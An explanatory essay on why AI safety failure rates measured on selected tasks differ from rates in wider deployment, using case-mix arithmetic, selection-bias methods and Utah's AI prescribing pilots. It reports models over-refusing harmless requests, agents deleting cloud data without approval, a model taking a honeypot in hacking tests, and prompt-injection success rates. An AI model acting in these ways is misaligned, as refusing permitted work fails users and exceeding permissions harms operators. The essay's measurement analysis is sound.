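# Why safety rates measured on selected tasks mislead when AI systems are deployed more widely

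## How a failure rate depends on the tasks it is measured on

Companies that build AI models publish figures for how often those models fail. To produce such a figure, somebody runs the model on a set of requests or tasks, counts the failures and divides by the number of tries. The result depends on the tasks as well as the model, much as a car's fuel consumption depends on where it is driven. The same model can fail at very different rates on two sets of tasks, and both figures can be correct.

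Two correct failure rates for the same model can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, as they do for GPT-5.4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the model produced violent content that OpenAI's policy disallows. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies. On *challenging prompts*, which are test conversations that OpenAI takes from real use because earlier models handled them badly, the rate was 16.9%, roughly 1,200 times as high. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, the rate was higher in ordinary use, at 11.4 per 100,000 replies, than on the challenging prompts, at 0.0%. Challenging prompts therefore don't always produce a higher failure rate, perhaps because a new model can learn to handle the prompts its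 predecessors failed on and still fail on others. Automated graders counted the failures and make mistakes, but these could hardly account for a thousandfold difference.

### Rates and their denominators

The *per-opportunity rate* is the number of failures (or successes) divided by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. The *task pool* is the set of tasks or requests that supplies those occasions, and its *case mix* is the share of the pool in each class of difficulty or hostility. After release, the pool depends on the *deployment scope*, the range of tasks, users, tools and permissions that a system has in use. That range can be very wide for an *agent*, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents doing work as varied as sorting email and cyber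 espionage.

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, so a single rate over a mixture of the two means very little. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separate figures for harmless responses to harmful requests and for *over-refusal*, which is declining harmless requests.

The rate still depends mostly on the pool of tasks. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has filters that pass requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such hand-over. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, and that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals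 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The company's figure counts sessions, while the others count tasks or questions. That difference should if anything raise the hand-over rate in everyday use, because a single request that trips a filter is enough for the whole session to count.

OpenAI prefers a *safe completion rate*, the share of responses that break no safety policy, whether or not the model refused. OpenAI publishes this rate on its challenging prompts in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, and warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

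An agent's *success rate* is the number of tasks it completes divided by the number it attempts, so the rate depends on what the evaluator counts as an attempt. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the older model's substitute answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

An *incident rate* counts harmful or unauthorised events per action, per task, per session or per user. Without the unit it is close to useless. GPT-6 Astra has at least these:

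- When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, a monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval.
- In workplace tests that OpenAI made deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%.
- When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%.

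The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. On those same 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised milder flags on 13.62%, more than two hundred times the share with serious flags. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes a separate failure rate for each definition of failure from the same 9,000 outputs per model.

### The case-mix formula

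One line of arithmetic accounts for how the pool moves the rate. Sort the pool into classes, and then:

**overall failure rate = sum over classes of (share of the pool in the class × failure rate in the class)**

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine cases, 2% of difficult ones and 20% of hostile ones, where the user is trying to make it fail. These rates stay fixed, and only the share of each type of case changes.

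| Class of case (invented) | Failure rate | Share in narrow deployment | Share in wide deployment | Share in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| Difficult | 2% | 5% | 18% | 50% |
| Hostile | 20% | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.195%** | **0.84%** | **11%** |

In the wide deployment, the overall failure rate is 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.08% + 0.36% + 0.40% = 0.84%. Hostile cases are 2% of requests but cause almost half the failures.

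An estimate of the wide deployment's failure rate based only on the narrow deployment would be about a quarter of the true rate, while one based only on the test set would be thirteen times the true rate. The test set is still useful for studying failures, because a thousand tries on it yield about 110 of them, compared with two in the narrow deployment.

Weighting can mislead even when nobody has picked the cases on purpose. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres long. But a person walking across spends 20% of the time on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by walking time is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing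 on the longer ones. In the model, long spans stand for parts of the task space where an AI system knows little. A benchmark that averages over spans will therefore make the system look better than it is for users whose tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Real users may not spread their tasks that way, since people learn to avoid what doesn't work, but the arithmetic holds for any pool of tasks in which the weak spots take up more room than their number suggests.

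Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply the weighting to real data. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass–fail proportions as their main or only measure. They recommend calling such a number an "empirical rate" rather than a "probability", and multiplying it by how common each kind of request is in actual use. Their illustration takes an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and request frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations:

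- Self-harm: the model refused 97.8% of requests, and such requests make up 0.05% of conversations. The product of the unrefused share and the frequency is about 1 per 100,000.
- Sexual content: the model refused 84.8%, and such requests make up 5.93%. The product is about 900 per 100,000. (The paper prints a figure near 120, which its own formula does not give.)

The unrefused shares differ by a factor of seven and the products by a factor of about 800. The multiplication is valid only if WildChat requests in a category are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, which may not be true.

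The case mix can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the developer of the invented model halves its failure rate in every class, then moves it from the narrow deployment to the wide one. The overall rate still more than doubles, from 0.195% to 0.42%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Measuring Spatial Allocative Efficiency in Basketball* (Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn, 2020) reports a real example from 224,567 shots in the 2016–17 NBA season. Over the whole court, players who shot more often scored slightly fewer points per shot, if there was any relation at all, but within every region, players who shot more often scored more per shot.

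Which of two AI models appears safer can depend on the pool of prompts used to compare them. Williams and colleagues report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, disallowed content about violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. On a set of challenging prompts, it rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

### Splitting a change into its parts

When a failure rate moves between one pool and another, the natural question is how much of the movement comes from a different mix and how much from the model doing better or worse on the same kind of case. Demographers worked on this long before anyone had a chatbot to measure. A town can have a higher death rate than its neighbour simply because its people are older. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a formula for separating the two effects, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in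 *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write out in modern notation. Call the pools A and B. For each class, let *a* and *b* be its share in A and in B, and let *f* and *g* be its failure rate in A and in B. Then:

**rate in B − rate in A = Σ (b − a) × (f + g)/2 + Σ (g − f) × (a + b)/2**

The left sum is the change in mix, weighted by each class's average failure rate. The right sum is the change in failure rates within classes, weighted by each class's average share.

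In the invented example, the failure rate within each class stayed the same, so the whole rise from 0.195% to 0.84% comes from the change in the mix of tasks. If the wide deployment also gives the model more permissions, and difficult cases there fail 3% of the time instead of 2%, the overall rate becomes 1.02%, which is 0.825 percentage points higher than in the narrow deployment. By Kitagawa's formula, the change in mix accounts for 0.71 points of that rise and the change in failure rates within classes accounts for 0.115.

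The increase can also be split using other weightings. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first change the mix while holding the old failure rates fixed, then change the failure rates under the new mix. On the same invented numbers, this gives 0.645 points for mix and 0.18 for the change within classes. Both versions add up to 0.825, but they divide the overlap differently. The overlap is the extra failures that arise because difficult cases became both more common and more failure-prone. A statement such as "most of the increase is mix" therefore needs its formula alongside. Singh and colleagues also warn against looking only at the total. In their hypothetical, an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, but this small overall difference could hide a drop for one group of patients that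 is large enough to do harm.

The version with fixed failure rates also shows what *reweighting* can do. Reweighting applies the class failure rates from the old pool to the new pool's shares, a method also used in practice to make forecasts from deployment data. For the wide deployment with extra permissions, reweighting predicts a failure rate of 0.84%, but the true rate is 1.02%. The 0.18-point gap is exactly the effect of the change in failure rates within classes, because reweighting corrects only for the change in mix.

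The 0.84% figure depends on the 20% failure rate for hostile cases, which came from the table. The narrow deployment had no hostile cases, so nobody could have learned that rate from its logs. An analyst with only the logs could reweight the routine and difficult cases and would get about 0.45%, roughly half of 0.84%. When a class is absent from the first pool, there is no observed rate to reweight, and the lack of recorded failures does not mean that its failure rate is zero.

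Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, build this gap into their method. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, trained on census data from West Virginia. It is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To explain the drop they construct a set of shared cases, people who could plausibly have come from either state, and split the change in three:

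- a rise in the frequency of familiar but harder cases, with the model's old error rates;
- a change in the error rates themselves, on the shared cases only;
- poor performance on kinds of people who are common in Maryland and rare or missing in West Virginia.

The remedy depends on the cause of the drop. Reweighting the West Virginia data helps when Maryland just has more of the hard cases that West Virginia also has. If people of the same description have different odds of employment in the two states, the developer may need new data or new variables. For the unfamiliar groups, someone has to collect data in Maryland. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between "familiar but harder" and "rare" is a bit arbitrary. A bigger limitation for safety purposes is that the calculation needs outcomes from the new pool, so it can explain a drop that has already happened but can't estimate in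 advance how a system will perform on unseen cases.

### From one opportunity to many

A per-opportunity rate also has to survive multiplication. If each opportunity fails with chance *p*, it passes with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* opportunities all pass with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

**chance of at least one failure in n opportunities = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At the narrow deployment's invented failure rate of 0.195%, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over a hundred requests and 86% over a thousand. At the wide deployment's rate of 0.84%, the chance is 57% over a hundred requests.

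The formula makes the strong assumptions that the opportunities are independent and that *p* is the same for each. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failures in a standard-style safety test cluster on a small set of prompts. Suppose, as an extreme and again invented case, that two out of 1,000 prompts always fail and the rest never do, for an overall failure rate of 0.2%. If a thousand users each send a prompt drawn at random, the probability of at least one failure is 86%, as the formula predicts. If one user picks a single prompt at random and sends it a thousand times, the probability is 0.2%. The expected number of failures is two in both situations, but in the second, the user sees a thousand failures with probability 0.2% and otherwise sees none.

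For the same reason, nobody can simply convert the 8.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra into a rate per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would be about 0.6%. If attackers achieved a few of their goals on every attempt and the rest on none, the average rate per attempt would be 8.5%.

### Three views of the published rates

Researchers and critics draw three different conclusions. Some think published failure rates make AI systems look too safe, because the tested tasks are easier or more benign than those the systems receive in wide use. Others think the rates make systems look too dangerous, because testers choose many cases intended to cause failures. A third view is that a developer can forecast the deployment rate well enough from the right sample. The invented example illustrates all three views. The narrow deployment understates the failure rate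 in wider use, the test set overstates it, and anyone who knew the failure rate for each class of task and each class's share of the wider deployment could have calculated the 0.84% rate in advance.

Which view fits real systems depends on four questions. The first is whether performance falls as a performer takes on more cases, so that the *marginal rate*, on the next cases added, is worse than the *average rate* over the cases taken on so far. The second is what people actually give agents to do, and whether the work gets harder or the agents' authority gets wider as people come to trust them. The third is who chooses the cases, since a developer, a tester and an attacker will each produce a different *selection effect*, a gap between the measured cases and the rest caused by how the cases were chosen. The fourth is how quickly a large volume of use reveals failures too rare for any test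 of ordinary size to catch.

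## The view that selected tasks make a system look too safe

Someone has to choose which cases a system gets before anyone can count its failures. People who think published rates make systems look too safe argue that this selection tends to favor easier cases at several stages, from test design to incident reporting. This can happen without anyone cheating, since it is sensible to release a new system where it works best and to have a doctor check its prescriptions.

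### Where the easier cases get picked

Selection starts with the people who write tests, because they need tasks that a person or program can grade. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, gives examples of how this shapes the tasks. MNIST's makers, who released a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits in 1998, made every digit the same size and centred it in its frame. FrontierMath's makers, who wrote a set of very hard mathematics problems, wanted less than a 1% chance of a lucky guess, so the answers are often large, unobvious numbers. Gradable tasks can be hard, as FrontierMath's problems take specialists hours or days. But a request like "sort out our accounts" has no answer key, so it rarely becomes a test item. Its goal is also vague, and nobody may notice a mistake.

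Operators then choose where to release the system. Utah has let several companies try AI prescribing under temporary exemptions from state rules. One of them, Legion, may only renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI can't change doses or prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, pregnancy or signs of mania. These are good rules, but they mean that Legion's failure rate won't show how the AI would treat a pregnant patient.

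Medicine had this problem long before AI. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

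Users also select tasks. Someone whose AI system keeps botching spreadsheets will probably stop giving it spreadsheets, and its failure rate will fall although the system hasn't improved. This is perhaps the weakest part of the argument, because people also hand over work they can't do themselves, and someone who can't program is a poor judge of which programs are hard to write. Finding out what people actually delegate requires data such as Anthropic's records of agent use.

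Finally, people catch errors before anyone counts them as incidents. Doctronic, another company in Utah, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first phase of its pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that reviewers re-examine each disagreement between the AI and the doctor and score it for risk. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, notes that the incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic records the errors that its doctors catch, but an office worker who corrects an AI's formula before sending out a spreadsheet usually records nothing.

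### Cases with missing outcomes

Suppose 1,000 patients ask a clinic's AI for a prescription, 800 with simple cases and 200 with tricky ones. The AI chooses the wrong treatment in 1% of simple cases and 15% of tricky ones. A nurse talks to every patient first and sends most of the tricky cases to a doctor instead. She doesn't write down what she bases her decisions on, so both kinds of patient look the same in the clinic's records.

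| Invented example | Plain cases | Tricky cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who apply | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures if the AI treated everyone | 8 | 30 | 38 (3.8%) |
| Patients the nurse lets through | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Failures among those let through | 8 | 6 | 14 (1.7%) |

The clinic measures a failure rate of 1.7%. If it stops using the nurse and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 3.8%. Reweighting the old results can't predict this rise, because the records show only one class of patient.

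This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, which Lakkaraju and co-authors described in a 2017 paper about decisions such as bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases him. Someone who tests an algorithm on past cases therefore has outcomes only for the people judges released, and the judges may have noticed things in the courtroom that aren't in the files. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI in general, which is that the evaluation data come from the decision process the AI is supposed to improve.

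Without further assumptions, the clinic can conclude very little about how the AI would have done with the 160 patients whom the nurse sent to a doctor. The AI's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if it had treated all of them correctly, to 17.4%, if it had failed them all.

Lakkaraju and co-authors narrow gaps like this by comparing lenient and strict decision-makers. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because that group has the fewest missing outcomes. They let the algorithm choose more of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compare its failure rate with that judge's. The comparison works if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. A clinic with several nurses could use the same idea. If one nurse sends almost every patient to the AI, her patients' outcomes will show most of the failures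 that her stricter colleagues prevent, but not what would have happened to the patients she holds back.

An older account comes from the economist James Heckman, who in 1979 treated selection as an error that a statistician can estimate. His model has one equation for whether a case enters the measured pool and another for how it turns out:

**a case enters the pool if zγ + u > 0**

**outcome: y = xβ + e**

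Here *y* could be a score for how badly a treatment went. The recorded facts that affect entry are *z*, those that affect the outcome are *x*, and γ and β are their weights. Everything unrecorded goes into *u* and *e*. Heckman assumes that these two follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ. If *u* has a standard deviation of 1 and *e* has a standard deviation of σ, then among the cases that enter:

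**average outcome = xβ + ρσ × λ(zγ)**

The last term is the bias. In the clinic, the patients whom the nurse lets through for unrecorded reasons will do better, so ρ is negative and the measured harm is too low. The factor λ is the height of the normal curve at zγ divided by the area under the curve to the left of zγ, and that area is the chance that such a case gets in. λ is about 0.1 when 95% of similar cases get in, 0.8 when half do and 1.8 when one in ten does. A rate therefore needs little correction if the operator accepts nearly every case, but may need a lot if the operator accepts only the most promising tenth.

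Heckman's correction is to estimate the entry equation first, compute λ for each case that got in, and add it to the outcome equation as another variable. The analyst also needs records of the rejected cases, which a company may not have kept. It helps a great deal to have a variable that affects entry but not the outcome, such as how busy the nurse was that day.

### The energy-report experiments

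In both accounts, the problem comes from reasons for selection that nobody recorded. It is hard to measure how much such reasons matter in practice, because that takes many trials of the same intervention in different places. Allcott found such a set of trials at Opower, an American company that mailed people reports on their electricity use. Each report compared the household with 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Because recipients were chosen at random, the difference in electricity use between them and the other households in a trial measures the reports' effect at that site.

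For the first ten sites, Allcott had detailed data on 508,295 households, including their past electricity use, income, type of heating and size of home. The reports cut electricity use at those sites by an average of 1.7% in the first year. Allcott then used two standard methods to predict the average effect at the 101 later sites. Adjusting the early result for differences between the average households at early and later sites gave about 1.9%. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave about 1.7%. The true average at the later sites was 1.26%.

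The predictions were too high by about a half and a third. Errors of that size in a national programme would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Adjusting for electric heating made one of the predictions worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites compared with 12% at the early ones. The adjustment therefore raised the forecast by 0.24 points, but the actual effect fell. Across the 101 later sites, the individual predictions did not correlate with the actual results.

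The household data left out much of what set the early sites apart. For-profit utilities mostly joined later, after other utilities had shown that the reports worked, and the reports had smaller effects on their customers. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users of electricity before moving on to others. Each new group at a utility saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. The data Allcott added on the utilities themselves explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

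Little of the difference between utilities came from deliberately choosing the best places. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten and had little idea where the reports would work best. An AI developer could likewise know each customer's industry, country and typical request and still underestimate failures among new customers, if the early ones happened to write clearer instructions or check the output more carefully. The size of Opower's error doesn't apply to AI, since Allcott measured the benefit of a letter, not how often a machine fails. But the forecast was wrong even though it was based on ten randomised trials with half a million households, which is better evidence than most AI developers have about their next customers.

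### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a narrow pool of cases. The pilot is limited to adults, and the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. It works from images of the face and a structured set of answers, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases before the pilot.

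Review by doctors loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out from the company's own account:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards.
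- From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a human.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events.

Suppose the first stage ends with 95 agreements out of 100 and no serious adverse events. The lack of serious events would be weak evidence about the AI, because it would be the result of an AI and two doctors working together. It would be fairly weak evidence even about the three of them. If one patient in 33 suffered serious harm on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no serious harm among 100 patients. Slow harms could also go unrecorded, since the first stage may last only four weeks. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a similar worry about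 Doctronic's refills, warning that patients who renew a drug without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or poor treatment "for months or years".

The agreement rate would be more useful, because it reflects errors that the doctors stopped. With 95 agreements out of 100, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The agreement rate may also make the AI look somewhat better than it is, because a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may accept a treatment that she wouldn't have picked herself.

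The second stage could settle one of these doubts. The patients are of the same kind, nobody checks the prescriptions in advance, and a doctor looks at every case afterwards, so ABC News' account implies no gap in the labels like the one at the invented clinic. If errors reach patients more often than before, the missing check is the likely reason. The monthly sample in the third stage could also give a fair estimate for these patients if the reviewers choose it at random.

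No stage of the pilot, however, measures how well the AI would handle severe acne, teenagers or drugs taken by mouth. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to the services in Nolla's proposal, but allows changes to the proposal if all parties sign them. If the parties add isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, the pilot will have no cases from which to estimate the risk.

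In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That review is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it isn't evidence that later phases will be safe, because doctors will no longer approve each refill in advance. Officials do require consistent safety in the first phase before the second can start. They also invited the board to look at how often doctors agree with the AI and how often it escalates a case. Both measures are better guides than a count of incidents.

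Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts Doctronic's agreement with doctors on prescriptions at more than 99%, compared with 96% for Nolla. Renewing an old prescription, as Doctronic does, is presumably easier than choosing a new one, as Nolla does, so the difference is in the direction we would expect if the view were right. But the two companies have different systems, treat different conditions and supplied their own numbers, so the comparison is only weak evidence that agreement falls when the work gets harder.

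### Whether early deployments are the harder ones

Early rates may also make a system look worse than it will be. The first operators of a new system lack experience, and the developer hasn't yet fixed its faults. Both problems should shrink with time. Selection can have the same effect. Allcott points out that organisations willing to try something new may already have several good programmes, so one more adds less than it would elsewhere. In the Opower data, large utilities were more likely to sign up, and the reports seem to have worked less well on their customers, perhaps because people in cities know their neighbours less well.

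The reply is right about a fixed pool of tasks. If Nolla's developers learn from the first 100 patients, the AI should make fewer mistakes with the next 500, who have the same condition and the same short list of treatments. The reply is less convincing when the pool widens, because developers find faults in the cases they see, and a pilot with no severe acne patients won't reveal the mistakes the AI makes with them. Some fixes do help everywhere, such as correcting a fault that sends prescriptions to the wrong pharmacy, which would protect every future patient whatever the diagnosis.

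Opower's experience is evidence against the reply but doesn't settle the question. Its results got worse over the years even as it gained experience, but a company that mails letters may have little to learn about doing it better. Operators of an AI agent with access to a company's files can make many more mistakes early on, and the agent's developer can replace the underlying model within months. Whether failure rates rise or fall after a release therefore depends on whether improvements outpace the added difficulty of the cases. Kitagawa's formula can separate these two effects only after someone has measured the failure rate in each class of case.

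### What the view predicts

If selection does make systems look too safe, several things should follow:

- When an operator widens a system's scope without changing the system, the failure rate on the added cases should be higher than the average so far. The same pattern should appear wherever people hand out the easiest work first, as in basketball, where analysts plot a player's scoring efficiency against his share of the team's possessions.
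- Part of the increase should remain after analysts reweight for every characteristic that they have on record.
- If an operator lets the system handle a random sample of the cases that it normally keeps back, with a human checking the results, the system should fail on these more often than on its usual work.
- When an operator removes human review and keeps the same kind of cases, incidents should rise towards the error rate that the reviewers had been recording.

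If the view is right, agreement between Nolla's AI and its doctors in Utah should stay about the same from the first stage to the second, and fall if the state extends the program to pills or severe acne. Equally high agreement on those harder cases, with the same version of the AI, would count against the view, at least for prescribing.

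## The view that safety tests make a system look too dangerous

Utah limited its prescribing pilots to easier cases to keep patients safe. People who write safety tests usually want harder cases, because developers can't learn what to fix from a test their model always passes. They look for the requests that models handle worst, so failure rates on these tests can be hundreds of times higher than in everyday use. Anyone who mistakes the test rate for the everyday rate will think the model is much more dangerous than it is.

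### How the tests became harder

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to perfect that the scores no longer show which model is better. OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content was saturated by August 2025. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported near-perfect results for its recent models, planned to stop publishing those results, and introduced the challenging prompts as a replacement, expecting lower scores on them. The safety report for GPT-6 Astra gives the same history.

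OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the challenging prompts as conversations closer to a "worst case". Most are very long and already contain bad replies from older models, so the new model has to continue from mistakes it might not have made.

When developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, published failure rates can rise even though the models are improving. The results for harassment, which includes threats and bullying, show how far apart the pools are:

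| Pool | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests, all categories | GPT-5 Thinking | Close to zero |
| Challenging prompts, harassment | GPT-5 Thinking | 18.5% |
| Challenging prompts, harassment | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.3% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations, harassment | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.047% |

The last figure is an estimate from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It is for a newer model, but improvement between models is unlikely to explain a several-hundred-fold gap, since GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.2 on most of the challenging prompts. The estimate also doesn't account for OpenAI's safeguards outside the model, so the company expects the true rate to be lower.

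The gap is just as large for agents. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, a set of hacking problems so difficult that it solved only 0.3% of them legitimately. The problems also contained a *honeypot*, which is bait that tempts a model to misbehave, and Sol took it in 59.6% of cases. But when OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its staff's coding tasks with Sol, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.131% of them. The two rates can't be compared exactly, because the honeypot test counts one kind of misbehaviour and the monitor looks for many. Still, using the honeypot rate to predict Sol's behaviour on the staff's coding tasks would greatly overestimate how often it misbehaves.

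### Testing a model without its product

Many tests also leave out part of what users get. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, every conversation begins with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on single harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless without a system prompt and 99.53% were harmless with the claude.ai prompt.

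The failure rate therefore fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, on the same kinds of request, so a different mix of cases can't explain the drop. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored lowest of the five Claude models in the comparison, but on claude.ai it was level with the best. The drawback was small, as the share of harmless requests it refused rose from zero to 0.34%.

Strict grading also raises the failure rate. In one test, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make an injection safer. Many of the responses that Anthropic's graders marked as failures discouraged drug use. Anthropic grades this strictly to see more of the ways a model might go wrong.

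The company also runs longer tests in which another Claude model plays the user and follows a plan written by policy experts. Fable 5.1 passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. It passed 73% of the conversations about biological weapons without a system prompt and 89% with the claude.ai prompt. The 27% failure rate without a system prompt is much higher than the 5.33% for single requests, but a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If each of ten replies had an independent 3% chance of being inappropriate, 26% of conversations would fail.

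About one in nine of the conversations on biological weapons still failed with the system prompt. Many companies also use Anthropic's models through its *API*, an interface for other people's software, where they write their own system prompts or use none. For their users, the results without a system prompt may be the better guide, although the tests leave out further safeguards that Anthropic applies to the API.

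### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can score well on tests with harmful requests by refusing almost everything. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family, scores high against attacks partly because it also tends to refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

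Tests of harmless requests have become saturated too. In February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it tried out a harder set. A program wrote harmless questions on sensitive subjects and then added academic framing or an elaborate justification. The new set was in English only, so the fairest comparison is with the English part of the old one:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, standard set | Harmless requests refused, harder set |
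|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

Opus 4.6 refused the most on the standard set and the least on the harder one. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length and then asks about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the long introduction as a possible attempt to trick it and refused. Opus 4.6 based its response on the question itself, which was harmless, and answered. Opus 4.6 was also more cautious with questions about explosives, which appear only in the standard set.

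Neither column shows how often these models refuse people in ordinary use, which depends on how many users explain themselves at such length. If few do, 8.50% would be a huge overestimate.

Anthropic also made harmful requests harder by disguising their intent, but this had much less effect. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.11% of the standard requests in English and 99.18% of the disguised ones. Requests that a tester calls hard may not be hard for the model, so the label alone doesn't show that a test overstates the failure rate.

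An average over many subjects can also hide a problem in one of them. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol overall, but it refuses 2.2% of harmless biology questions, twice Sol's 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested both models with their safeguards on and found that Sol refused 1% of harmless requests and Astra 4.7%. Astra's safeguards also caught more harmful requests, 82.9% compared with 66.2% for Sol's. Still, a biologist might find Astra more obstructive than Sol, while most other users find it less so.

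### False alarms from safety filters

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards sometimes flag harmless requests. The company said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct flags and depends on who is using the model.

Suppose that 90% of sessions are office work, where the safeguards trigger 1% of the time, and 10% are biology or cybersecurity, where they trigger 40% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. That figure would be accurate but would mislead nearly everyone, because office workers would see the safeguards much less often than it suggests and biologists much more often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says the rate applies to a user's "natural set of queries". Of his own queries, only those about the model's own safety report had triggered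 the safeguards.

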